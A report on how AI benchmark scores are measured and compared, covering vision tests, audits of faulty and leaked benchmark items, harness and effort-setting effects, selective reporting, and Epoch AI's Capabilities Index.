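The o1 model, for example, scored 54.5% on size puzzles and the same on shape puzzles. When it was given a description, its score rose to 98% on size puzzles but only to 55.5% on shape puzzles. It needed the pattern as well to reach 100% on shapes. So o1 failed size puzzles mostly because it misjudged sizes, but it failed shape puzzles because it didn't find the rule.

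The averages suggest that reasoning and perception improved at different times. From GPT-4o to o1, the score with a description rose by 18.6 points, about as much as the score on the picture alone. Adding the description raised GPT-4o's score by 23.3 points and o1's by 22.5. These results would be expected if o1 had become much better at finding patterns but hardly any better at perception.

From o1 to o3, the score with a description barely moved, from 88.7% to 89.3%, while the score on the picture alone rose by 11.4 points. Most of o3's improvement on these puzzles was therefore in perception, and it came about four months after the improvement in reasoning. Scores with a description were already close to their maximum, which left little room for a further gain in reasoning to show. But the benefit of a description also grew from GPT-4o to o1 and shrank with o3 on the log-odds scale, which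 allows for this.

GPT-4.5 complicates this account because it is not a reasoning model, yet a description raised its score by only 16.6 points, less than it raised o1's. It seems that OpenAI could improve perception separately from reasoning, perhaps with a larger model or different training images, and that these improvements reached its two series at different times.

The method is imperfect because a good description leaves out irrelevant details, which may also help a model to reason. Extra information can also lower scores. On puzzles that combined numbers and sizes, o4-mini scored 77.5% with a description but 60.5% when it was also told the pattern. *PuzzleVQA* (2024), which introduced the puzzles and this method, found that perception and pattern-finding were the main weaknesses of GPT-4V, an early version of GPT-4 that could take images. Both were still weaknesses in 2025, but much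 smaller ones.

### College questions and the missing picture

Many developers report results on MMMU, a test of expert knowledge with 11,500 college-level problems from 30 subjects and many types of pictures mixed into the text (Yue, Ni and colleagues, *MMMU*, 2023). Recent progress has been slow and fairly even. According to AI Stats, a website that collects scores reported by developers, GPT-5 scored 84.2% in August 2025, GPT-5.1 scored 85.4% in November, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 86% in April 2026. The testing company Vals AI ran the test itself in June, and Claude Fable 5 scored 89.3%, which put it in first place at the time (*Claude Fable 5*, 2026).

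Five points in ten months is a small gain, but the benchmark is close to saturation and the figures come from different testers. The choice of tester can make a large difference. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives an MMMU score of 92.8% for Gemini 3 Pro, which Google DeepMind released in November 2025. That is higher than the score with which Claude Fable 5 took the lead at Vals AI seven months later, so the difference between the two sources is as large as most of the gain over the period.

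It is also unclear how much vision MMMU requires. Chen and colleagues cite the 2024 MMStar study, which found that a model could score 42.9% on MMMU without seeing the pictures. Some of that score would come from lucky guesses, but a model can often work out the answer from the wording or from its knowledge of the subject. A model that learns more medicine or physics can therefore score higher on a vision test even if it gets no better at interpreting images.

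In *MMMU-Pro*, Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tried to stop models from answering MMMU questions without using the pictures. They removed questions that text-only models could answer, added more answer options to the rest, and created a version in which the model has to read the question from the image. Scores were between 16.8% and 26.9% lower than on MMMU, depending on the model. The added options make guessing harder, so not all of the drop is evidence that models ignored the pictures. But the size of the drop differed between models by about ten points, which is twice the gain on MMMU from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. Removing shortcuts from a test can therefore considerably change the apparent gap between two models.

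By the summer of 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the best MMMU-Pro score in Artificial Analysis's tests, as *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports. It was ahead of Claude Fable 5, which had led on the original MMMU in June.

### Tasks that small children can do

If knowledge can make up for weak vision, a better test of vision would use problems where knowledge doesn't help. BLINK, a benchmark from 2024, uses classic computer vision problems that need no special training, and people score 95.7% on it. Chen and colleagues described a substantial gap between people and the leading models on BLINK, then built a test of even more basic skills.

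The BabyVision benchmark has 388 questions of 22 types, based on textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development. The tasks include finding the one figure that differs from the others, following a line through a tangle, imagining a solid object from another side, and continuing a pattern. The researchers started with about 100 example images, searched the internet for similar ones, and discarded those that contained a lot of text or required cultural knowledge. They kept a question only if two experts independently judged that its answer was unambiguous and came mainly from the picture. About two thirds of the questions have no answer options, which makes guessing harder.

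Adults scored 94.1% on average. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%, about 15 points ahead of the next one. In a smaller pilot study, it was roughly 20% behind six-year-olds. The same model scored 92.8% on MMMU, so it did far better on college-level questions than on puzzles for children.

On BabyVision, the scores of models from the same few months differed much more than on MMMU, and the models ranked in a different order than on reasoning tests. The table compares their ARC-AGI-2 scores from the previous section with their scores on fine-grained discrimination, the part of BabyVision about small visual differences. Adults scored 92.3% on that part.

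| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | BabyVision, fine-grained discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 16% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.1% | 46.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.9% | 27.3% |

GPT-5.2 was almost 22 points ahead of Gemini 3 Pro on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, but 19 points behind it on visual discrimination. Claude Opus 4.5 also beat Gemini 3 Pro on ARC-AGI-2, but had less than a third of its score on the visual questions. A model can evidently be strong at reasoning and still have poor perception. The ranking also varied between tasks within BabyVision. GPT-5.2 scored 31.6% on following connecting lines and Gemini 3 Pro scored 13.2%, compared with 89.5% for adults.

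These results are good evidence that perception was weak in late 2025, but they show little about how fast it was improving. Chen and colleagues compared models that were all recent at the time, and without scores for GPT-4o or o1 there is no earlier result to compare them with. A score of 49.7% could follow rapid progress from near zero or years without progress. Researchers looking for a weakness also tend to pick tasks that current models fail.

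Models might also recognize more in an image than they can put into words. People often solve a maze by drawing the route, so Chen and colleagues made a second version of 280 questions in which an image or video generator draws its answer onto the picture. Generators such as Google's Nano Banana Pro were unreliable but showed promise at following lines and spotting small differences, two tasks that gave models that answer in words trouble. Some of the gap to human performance may therefore come from having to answer in text, though probably not most of it.

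### Zooming and cropping

A model can also make up for weak perception by looking again. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini can manipulate an image while reasoning about it, for example by zooming in or cropping. OpenAI's *Thinking with images* reports a score of 95.7% with this method on V*, a benchmark that requires finding a small detail in a large picture, and says that the method largely solves the benchmark. It also says that the models still made basic perception mistakes, sometimes after choosing the right part of the image to look at.

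Toh's team found that perception improved between o1 and o3, but the study did not compare o3 with and without image tools. The newer model may have learned to take in more at first sight, or it may have been better at examining the parts that mattered. The difference matters for forecasting because adding a zoom function is a one-off improvement, whereas better training might continue to bring gains from one model to the next.

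Tools are unlikely to help much on tasks that need only a single look at an image, and the new models sometimes did worse on these. Roboflow, a company that sells computer-vision software, tested o3 and o4-mini on seven everyday tasks, such as counting objects and reading documents. Its *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* reports that o4-mini passed four and o3 passed three, fewer than GPT-4.1 and even its smallest version, GPT-4.1 Nano. Both reasoning models had trouble with counting, which most other models could do reliably. Seven tasks are far too few for a ranking, and o3 was clearly ahead of GPT-4.1 on the 2,000 PuzzleVQA puzzles, but the result suggests that the gains from the first reasoning models did not extend to every kind of visual task.

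### Screens and sheet music

Models that operate a computer need to find the right button before they can click it. ScreenSpot-Pro tests whether a model can point to the right item when given a screenshot and an instruction. In OpenAI's launch results, GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7%, compared with 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 87.3% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. None of the three used tools, so cropping the screenshot cannot explain the improvement.

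GPT-6 Astra made about two thirds fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, a bigger improvement than on most of the text tests in the same announcement. As with the text tests, though, the gain is much smaller when measured against a rival. Anthropic's model, which had been out since June, was already within 5.4 points of GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI was partly catching up.

Finding things on a screen is only one part of using a computer. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whole computer tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol 65.7%, a gain less than half as large as on ScreenSpot-Pro, though GPT-6 Astra took about 47% less time per task in OpenAI's simulations.

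The largest improvement on any visual test in the announcement was in reading sheet music. The test measures how closely a model's transcription of printed string quartets matches the correct one, with 1 as a perfect score. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.19 and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.84. This could well be a jump, but there are only two scores, both from the developer, and none for rival models. Reading music is a narrow skill, and a developer might be able to improve it quickly by adding suitable examples to the training data. In that case the gain would not imply a similar one in other skills, such as reading engineering drawings.

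Short series like this are usual for vision tests. GPQA Diamond has scores from a dozen record-setting models over two years, while the scores on Toh's puzzles end in April 2025 and those on BabyVision begin with models from the second half of that year. No set of images has scores from both periods, so we can't tell from these tests whether progress in perception has sped up since o3. Launch announcements don't fill the gap, because developers give most of their attention to other skills. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, for instance, introduces its benchmark results by claiming that the model sets a new bar in coding and the sciences.

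Indices that combine many benchmarks into one number have the same imbalance. They consist mostly of text tests, so a large improvement in vision, such as GPT-6 Astra's at finding items on a screen, may hardly change the number.

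## Audits of the tests: what changes when the evaluation suite changes

A comparison of two generations works only if both models take the same test under the same conditions. During 2026 OpenAI and Epoch AI found serious errors in several of the benchmarks discussed so far, while other organisations changed their questions, software or scoring. Any of these changes can raise or lower a new model's score, and so create or hide a jump on a chart.

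### Faulty items and false ceilings

On most faulty test items, a correct answer counts as wrong. If a share f of the items have this fault, a perfect model scores only 1 − f. Scores level off below that point, as if models had stopped improving.

The best score on SWE-bench Verified levelled off, rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. To find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible, OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 tasks (of 500) that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59.4% of those 138 tasks.

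The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required a detail missing from the description. One task is to change a program that draws diagrams of code. Its tests import a function named get_annotation, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that weren't in the description. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests check for three because the original programmer fixed all three at once.

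The 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved all the others would score about 84%. Claude Opus 4.5, at 80.9%, was already close to that. This ceiling could explain why Anthropic's gains seemed to slow after May 2025, even in log-odds. The log-odds rose by 1.0 in the seven months up to Claude Opus 4 and by 0.5 in the six months after it. With 84% as the maximum score, both gains become 1.5.

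That result can't be taken literally, because it assumes that no model ever passed a faulty task, and GPT-5.2 passed 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The reviewers also looked only at tasks that o3 often failed, so nobody knows how many of the other 362 have faults. Still, the slowdown on this benchmark is now very weak evidence that progress slowed.

FrontierMath had even more errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch AI released a corrected version on 12 June. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

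In Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, the audit corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7. If the errors in all 19 caused correct answers to be marked wrong, the maximum score was 62%, and the best score of May 2026, 48%, was already more than three quarters of that. Much of the rise to 97.6% in September would then have come from correcting the test. Some errors were probably less serious, so this is an upper limit on the effect. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch AI's posts, reports that the correction raised scores across the board and left the rankings broadly similar. An artificially low maximum tends to hide the size of the gaps between models more than their order.

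Faults can also raise scores. After its first audit, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI audited the benchmark's 731 public tasks. Its paper *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 27.4% of the tasks to be broken, and software engineers judged 34.1% to be broken. OpenAI estimated the share at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

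If all the tasks that reviewers considered broken had rejected correct solutions, no model could have scored above 70%. At least 10 points of the 80.3% score therefore came from those tasks. Some of them have tests that check too little, so an incomplete solution passes. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. On other tasks, the model may have guessed or remembered the hidden requirement. This makes the 57-point rise on SWE-bench Pro hard to adjust up or down.

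### Leaked answers

If the answers to a test are in a model's training data, the model can score well by remembering them. Suppose it can genuinely solve a share a of the tasks, and remembers the answers to a share q, spread evenly over easy and hard tasks. Its score is then

a + q(1 − a)

If a model answers 60% of unseen questions correctly, and 20% of a test's questions have leaked into its training data with their answers, it will score 68% on the test, assuming it gets every leaked question right. Two generations of equal ability would therefore differ by 8 points if only the second had seen the leaked answers. Developers collect training data up to a cutoff date, so a whole test can enter the data between one generation and the next, which makes a leak a plausible cause of a false jump.

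SWE-bench is particularly exposed because its tasks and solutions come from public software projects. To find out what models had memorized, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about every task, with up to 15 turns to vary its approach. GPT-5 was given the solution, so a second model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. All three models could reproduce solutions or exact details of some task descriptions. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash stated that task's new rule for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

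Memorized information also helps models pass faulty tests. One task requires a parameter called edit_only, which the description does not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that the parameter had been added to the software around version 4.1. Without the 31 almost impossible tasks, the model's score would have been about 74% instead of 80%. This difference is only a rough estimate of the effect of leaks, because the model may have solved some of the 31 without memorized answers and used memorized answers on other tasks that were fair.

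OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect models having seen its tasks in training, but its evidence does not establish this. The interviews show that models had seen some of the tasks. This would create a false jump only if the newer model had seen more of them than the older one, which OpenAI did not measure.

Test items newer than a model's training data offer a better check. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack, and in OpenAI's launch results GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5%. OpenAI then built a version from vulnerabilities published between June and August 2026, after GPT-6 Astra's training data ended in April. The scores fell to 39.0% and 5.5%. Leaked test items in the training data may explain part of the drop, although the new vulnerabilities may also be harder to exploit. But GPT-6 Astra's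 lead grew from 21.5 points to 33.5, so its advantage over the older model is unlikely to come mainly from memory.

### The harness on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, consists of simple two-dimensional games without instructions. The player must discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games, and a model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

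A game can take hundreds of moves, and the model receives only what the harness includes in its next prompt. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward any notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and it replaces the record with a summary when the record gets too long (compaction). On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The Provider Adapter run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the Standard run.

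OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why memory matters so much on this benchmark. The official harness discarded all of GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

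OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra then listed 99.9% next to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. Both of the lower scores come from the Standard harness. A footnote said that GPT-6 Astra had run with different settings, but the comparison spread without it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the technology news site's own launch coverage had made the same mistake. With the Standard harness throughout, the scores are:

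| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The best score rose by 30 points in the four months to late July and by another 32.5 in the next six weeks. This is a sharp acceleration in points, but the log-odds rose at nearly the same rate throughout, about 1.1 a month up to Claude Opus 5 and 1.0 a month from there to GPT-6 Astra. If the last score were 99.9%, the second rate would be 5.7 a month and the chart would show a very large jump, mostly due to the harness.

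ARC Prize describes GPT-6 Astra as a "step-function change", and the log-odds can't rule that out. They depend heavily on the first score, 0.50%, and the benchmark measures efficiency, so its scores are not simply shares of tasks solved. The step was also much larger within OpenAI's family of models, from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months.

The effect of a harness also differs between models, so adding a fixed number of points can't correct for it. Strands Agents, an open-source harness project, claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.16% officially. TNW mentions that the same model cleared every level with a harness from Nvidia. If these results hold on the same games that ARC Prize uses, the 32-point gap between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra almost disappears when each model has a harness that suits it. ARC Prize now publishes results from both of its harnesses. The Standard one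 is better for comparing generations, while the Provider Adapter is closer to what customers get.

### Reasoning effort and number of attempts

Developers let customers choose how much reasoning a model does before it answers. On version 5 of the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis gives GPT-6 Astra 43 points at low effort, 52 at medium (the default) and 57 at maximum. The maximum setting takes about six times as long per task as the low one. GPT-6.2 Astra later scored 5 points higher than GPT-6 Astra when both ran at maximum effort. Comparing the new model at maximum effort with the old one at its default would have doubled the gain to 10 points.

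Running a model at higher effort can cost less. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low effort for about $38,000 and 62.7% at maximum effort for $26,000, perhaps because better reasoning about the game reduces the number of moves needed. With the Provider Adapter, the effort setting made little difference, and the model scored 96.7% even with reasoning switched off. Two tests at the same effort setting can therefore involve very different amounts of computation.

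Allowing more attempts also raises scores. A model that solves a task with probability p succeeds at least once in k independent attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt. If all tasks were equally hard, the formula would predict 96% in four attempts, but Sol solved only 68.7% because it tended to fail the same tasks again. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% in one attempt and 99.2% in four. Its lead was 32 points with one attempt each and 30.5 with four each, but comparing Astra's four-attempt score with Sol's one-attempt score would inflate the lead to 43.

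OpenAI's launch table reports the best score from several effort settings. Because scores are noisy, this tends to give a figure that is a little too high, especially on a small test. FrontierMath Tier 4 has 41 private problems, so a score of 83% has a standard error of about 6 points.

Published scores may not be final. According to TNW, *Fortune* compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement and found five altered figures. Claude Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath Tier 4 went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%, which changed GPT-6 Astra's lead over it from about 10 points to 20 and then to 15. The highest and lowest of these scores differ by four problems. OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, use the word "benchmaxxing" for re-running evaluations under different conditions until the score improves.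 Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI gave a less suspicious explanation, that settings and graders often change in the last hours before a launch. He suggested that companies say what changed whenever they revise a published score.

### An index that changes its tests

A combined index changes whenever its makers replace one of its tests. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine versions of the Intelligence Index for 2026, and by November none of its tests were the same as in January. GPT-6 Astra scored 61, 53 and 57 on successive versions of the index, although the model itself had not changed.

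| Version | Introduced | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | August 2026 | 60.9 | 61.2 | 65.7 |
| 4.3 | September 2026 | 47 | 53 | 53 |
| 5 | October 2026 | – | 57 | – |

The drop from 61 to 53 came from harder tests. In version 4.2, released the day after GPT-6 Astra, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond because it was saturated and added two difficult tests of office work and long documents. Version 4.3, released within days, replaced a banking support test with AutomationBench and an older edition of Terminal-Bench with Terminal-Bench 4.0. Version 5 then removed four more tests and added three, including Terminal-Bench Science, on which GPT-6 Astra is unusually strong.

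The gaps between models also changed. GPT-6 Astra led GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.3 points on version 4.1.1, 4 points on version 4.2 and 6 points on version 4.3. It trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by 4.5 points on version 4.1.1 and was level with it on version 4.3.

Roughly two thirds of the 6-point lead came from two of the index's eleven components, one of which had just been added. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra had cut its hallucination rate, a measure of how often it guesses when it lacks a fact, from 92% to 51%. At a weight of 5%, that adds about 2 points to the index. A 19-point gain on Terminal-Bench 4.0, at a weight of 10%, adds another 2. GPT-6 Astra did worse than its predecessor on some other tests, including GDPval, a set of tasks from 44 occupations. TNW also lists declines in banking support, scientific Python and long-context reasoning. The index no longer includes any of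 these four tests.

Artificial Analysis had planned version 5 for months and says it held back changes to keep the index stable during major launches, which reasonably explains timing that might otherwise look suspicious. The figures 0.3 and 6 are averages over different sets of skills, so neither is the true size of the step between the generations.

Even small updates to the evaluation suite can matter when models are this close. For version 4.1.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed only the edition of one test and the models that grade some of the answers. Most scores moved by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a score of 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol in July, and OpenAI's table listed the same, unchanged model at 60.9 in September. That difference of about two points is several times the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on the same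 version.

Scores from different versions should therefore never be plotted on one line. Artificial Analysis scored GPT-6.2 Astra and its predecessor on the same version and measured a gain of 5 points, which puts Astra at about 62 on version 5. The gain would look close to zero if that score were compared with the predecessor's 61 on version 4.1.1, and would look like 9 points if it were compared with the 53 on version 4.3.

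### Which results developers report

A developer can report every score it publishes accurately and still exaggerate the gap between two models by leaving out the tests on which the new one did badly. For example, GDPval's tasks come from OpenAI, but OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra has no GDPval score. In Artificial Analysis's version of the test, GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points below GPT-5.6 Sol (Elo is a rating based on pairwise comparisons, as in chess). OpenAI did report a GDPval score for GPT-6.2 Astra, which gained 6.2 points on a newer edition of the test.

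OpenAI may have had other reasons. Artificial Analysis uses its own graders, so OpenAI's internal results may have been better. Artificial Analysis also noticed that GPT-6 Astra took an average of 24 steps on these tasks, compared with 45 for its predecessor, so it may have stopped too soon. But customers who read only the announcement would not have learned of the drop.

Dropping a benchmark can also be the right decision. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified because it had found faults and leaks in the benchmark, but an outsider can't easily distinguish such a decision from a convenient one. An organisation that does not sell models could help guard against this by choosing the tests before it sees the results.

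### Harder tests in place of saturated ones

Evaluators eventually have to drop saturated tests. In January 2026, according to VentureBeat, Artificial Analysis removed three benchmarks that AI companies had long cited in their marketing. Evaluators usually look for replacements on which current models do badly, and that affects how later progress appears.

As models improve, scores on a test can follow an S-curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off, as with the tests that Epoch AI chose for GPT-4 and GPT-5. A chart that moves from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 and then to ARC-AGI-3 therefore shows one rapid climb after another, even if ability rises steadily.

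Picking individual questions because a model failed them also makes other models look better by comparison. Suppose test writers draft 1,000 questions, a current model has an even chance of answering each one correctly, and they keep the 500 or so it got wrong. That model scores 0% on the new test, but an equally able model would score about 50%, since some of the first model's failures were bad luck. The effect is usually smaller because real models tend to fail the same questions. But when GPT-5.6 Sol had three more attempts at the SRE-Bench tasks it had first failed, it solved about 29% of them, so luck can have a considerable effect. Running the original model again on the new test removes most of this false gain.

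Choosing test items that models fail also selects faulty items, because models fail those too. Epoch AI had estimated that 5 to 10% of SWE-bench Verified tasks contained errors, but OpenAI found faults in nearly 60% of the tasks that o3 often failed. In a harder test built from such tasks, the faults would cap scores well below 100%, and progress might appear to stall long before models had mastered the skill.

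### How to compare two generations fairly

The following procedure avoids most of these problems.

1. Use the same items for both models. Developers have not always done so. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. Leaving out a few tasks makes little difference at 60%, but it can matter when two models are a point apart.
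2. Check the items before looking at the new model's results, and score both models again after any correction. Include some items that are more recent than the training data of either model, in case the older ones have leaked.
3. Run both models in the same harness. If a developer recommends its own, run both models in that one as well, where this is possible, and report all four scores.
4. Set the same budget of tokens, time and attempts. On FrontierMath, for example, Epoch AI allows every model up to a million tokens per problem and makes it submit an answer in its next message once it has used 660,000. Report scores at several effort settings, so that a reader can compare the models at equal cost.
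5. Re-run the old model instead of copying its published score. When Epoch AI upgraded its SWE-bench harness in February 2026, scores improved significantly. It tested the key models again, and its main chart now leaves out all results from the old harness.
6. Repeat the runs, and count on how many items each model succeeded where the other failed. On a test of 41 problems, a difference of two or three is well within chance.

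Testers skip re-running the old model on the new tests more often than any other step, because it costs money and the old model may no longer be available. Without those results, they can only compare the two generations indirectly, through other models that were run on both the old and new tests.

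## Combined indices: putting every model on one scale

Suppose an old model took only an easy test and a new model took only a hard one. Their scores can't be compared directly, but a third model that took both tests can connect them. Suppose also that the two tests separate models equally sharply, with a slope of 1 on the S-shaped curve introduced earlier. The old model scores 50% on the easy test. The third model scores 88% on the easy test, which puts it 2 units of ability above the old one, and 12% on the hard test, which puts it 2 units below that test's difficulty. The new model scores 50% on the hard test, so its ability equals that test's difficulty. It is therefore 2 units above the third model and 4 units above the old one.

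If the hard test had a slope of only 0.5, the same scores would put the new model 6 units above the old one. An analyst needs two models that took both tests to estimate the slope. The easy test gives the distance between those two models, which the analyst can then compare with the gap between their scores on the hard test.

### The Rosetta Stone method

Ho and colleagues used this idea to connect 179 models through 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI compares the result to chess, where players and puzzles share a rating scale. The data included 1,324 scores, covering about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own tests, which use a consistent set-up, and the rest came from outside sources, where the harness often differed between models. The researchers left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, since these do little to connect the tests.

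They then estimated all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, starting with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. The program adjusted these values to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. It used no release dates or figures for training computation, so nothing in the fit forces ability to rise steadily over time.

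However, the scores alone don't determine the scale's zero or unit. Predictions depend only on α(C − D), so they stay the same if we add 10 to every ability and difficulty, or if we double them all and halve every slope. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. They suggest reading other gaps as fractions of the gap between these two models. For example, o1-mini, at 2.16, is about halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

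For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81% of the variation on average. That is a good fit for such a simple model, although it had been fitted to the same scores. The newest benchmarks are harder to place because few models do well on them, so most of their scores are on the flat bottom of the curve. Ho and colleagues think the method probably overestimates how difficult these benchmarks are.

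### How Epoch AI builds the public index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same formula with new data and a more convenient scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 130 and GPT-5 is 150. Google DeepMind funded the original paper and some of its researchers helped write it, but Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index as an independent product.

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Epoch AI runs 13 of the benchmarks itself and takes 32 from outside leaderboards. For the other 14, mostly older tests such as MMLU, it uses developer-reported scores. Very few of the benchmarks test vision, and the list includes neither MMMU nor BabyVision.

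Before fitting, Epoch AI corrects for guessing. If random answers would earn a share g, a score s becomes

(s − g) ÷ (1 − g)

Adjusting for random guessing on a four-option test such as GPQA Diamond lowers GPT-4's score from 31% to 8% and GPT-5's from 85% to 80%. Epoch AI also scales up scores on benchmarks with a known share of faulty items, so that a perfect model would get 100%. It estimates that 40% of the items in the original FrontierMath Tier 4 are faulty, which raises the May 2026 record from 48% to 80%. If a model has taken both the original and the corrected version of a benchmark, Epoch AI counts only its score on the corrected version.

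For each benchmark, Epoch AI takes a model's best result at any effort setting, so the index reflects the upper end of what a model can do and may combine results from different settings. An older edition, shown in Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, scored each setting separately and gave GPT-5 mini 142.0 at medium effort. The September 2026 table gives the model a single score of 145.9, though some of the difference may come from other revisions.

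Epoch AI's *Methodology* also requires at least four of a model's scores to be between 10% and 90% after the corrections, because a score near either end is compatible with a wide range of abilities.

The slopes vary a great deal. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. This puts the famous climb on ARC-AGI-1 in a different light. The formula gives about 3% for GPT-4o and 59% for the released version of o3, close to the 5% and 53% they scored. Epoch AI fitted the slope partly to such scores, so the match is not independent evidence. Still, much of what looked like a leap is what an 18-point gain in ECI produces on a steep test. (Eighteen points in eleven months was itself fast.)

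### How the intervals are made

Ho and colleagues calculated each model's error bars by changing its estimated ability until the total error of the fit rose by 5%. The bars show how tightly the data constrain the estimate, but they don't give the probability that the true value lies within them.

Epoch AI's September 2026 table uses 500 bootstrap samples to estimate how much a model's score depends on which benchmark results happen to be available. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a version of this method. If a model has ten benchmark results, a program draws ten at random, putting each one back after drawing it, so some results count more than once and others not at all. The program estimates the model's ability from this altered set and repeats the process many times. The 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the estimates.

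Epoch AI's current documentation describes a Bayesian method instead, which produces a whole range of plausible values for every ability, difficulty and slope. It also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. If the expected score is μ, the typical error is

2σ√(μ(1 − μ))

where σ is the benchmark's noise at a score of 50%. With a σ of 10 points, the typical error is 6 points at 90% and 2 points at 99%.

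With either method, the two anchor models have no interval because Epoch AI fixed their values. The other intervals describe each model's distance from the anchors and tend to be wider for models further away. GPT-5 Pro scores 150.3, close to an anchor, and its interval is 3.6 points wide. The interval is 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5 and 9.3 for GPT-4.

### Generation gaps in points

The September table allows comparisons between generations from different companies. The gains below are differences between the ECI values in brackets, and the rates are based on exact release dates.

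| Older model | Newer model | Gain | Months between | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (126.2) | GPT-5 (150.0) | 23.8 | 28.8 | 9.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus (126.5) | Claude Opus 4 (143.0) | 16.5 | 14.7 | 13.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 (143.0) | Claude Opus 5 (161.6) | 18.6 | 14.1 | 15.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (133.1) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (149.2) | 16.1 | 15.9 | 12.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (144.6) | Gemini 3 Pro (153.1) | 8.4 | 7.6 | 13.3 |

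The largest gain between generations is almost three times the smallest, but the fastest rate of improvement is only 1.6 times the slowest. GPT-5 had by far the largest gain over its predecessor but the slowest rate, because OpenAI waited more than two years before calling a model GPT-5. Google's gain looks small mainly because it came after less than eight months. Much of the difference in gains therefore comes from how long developers wait between generations.

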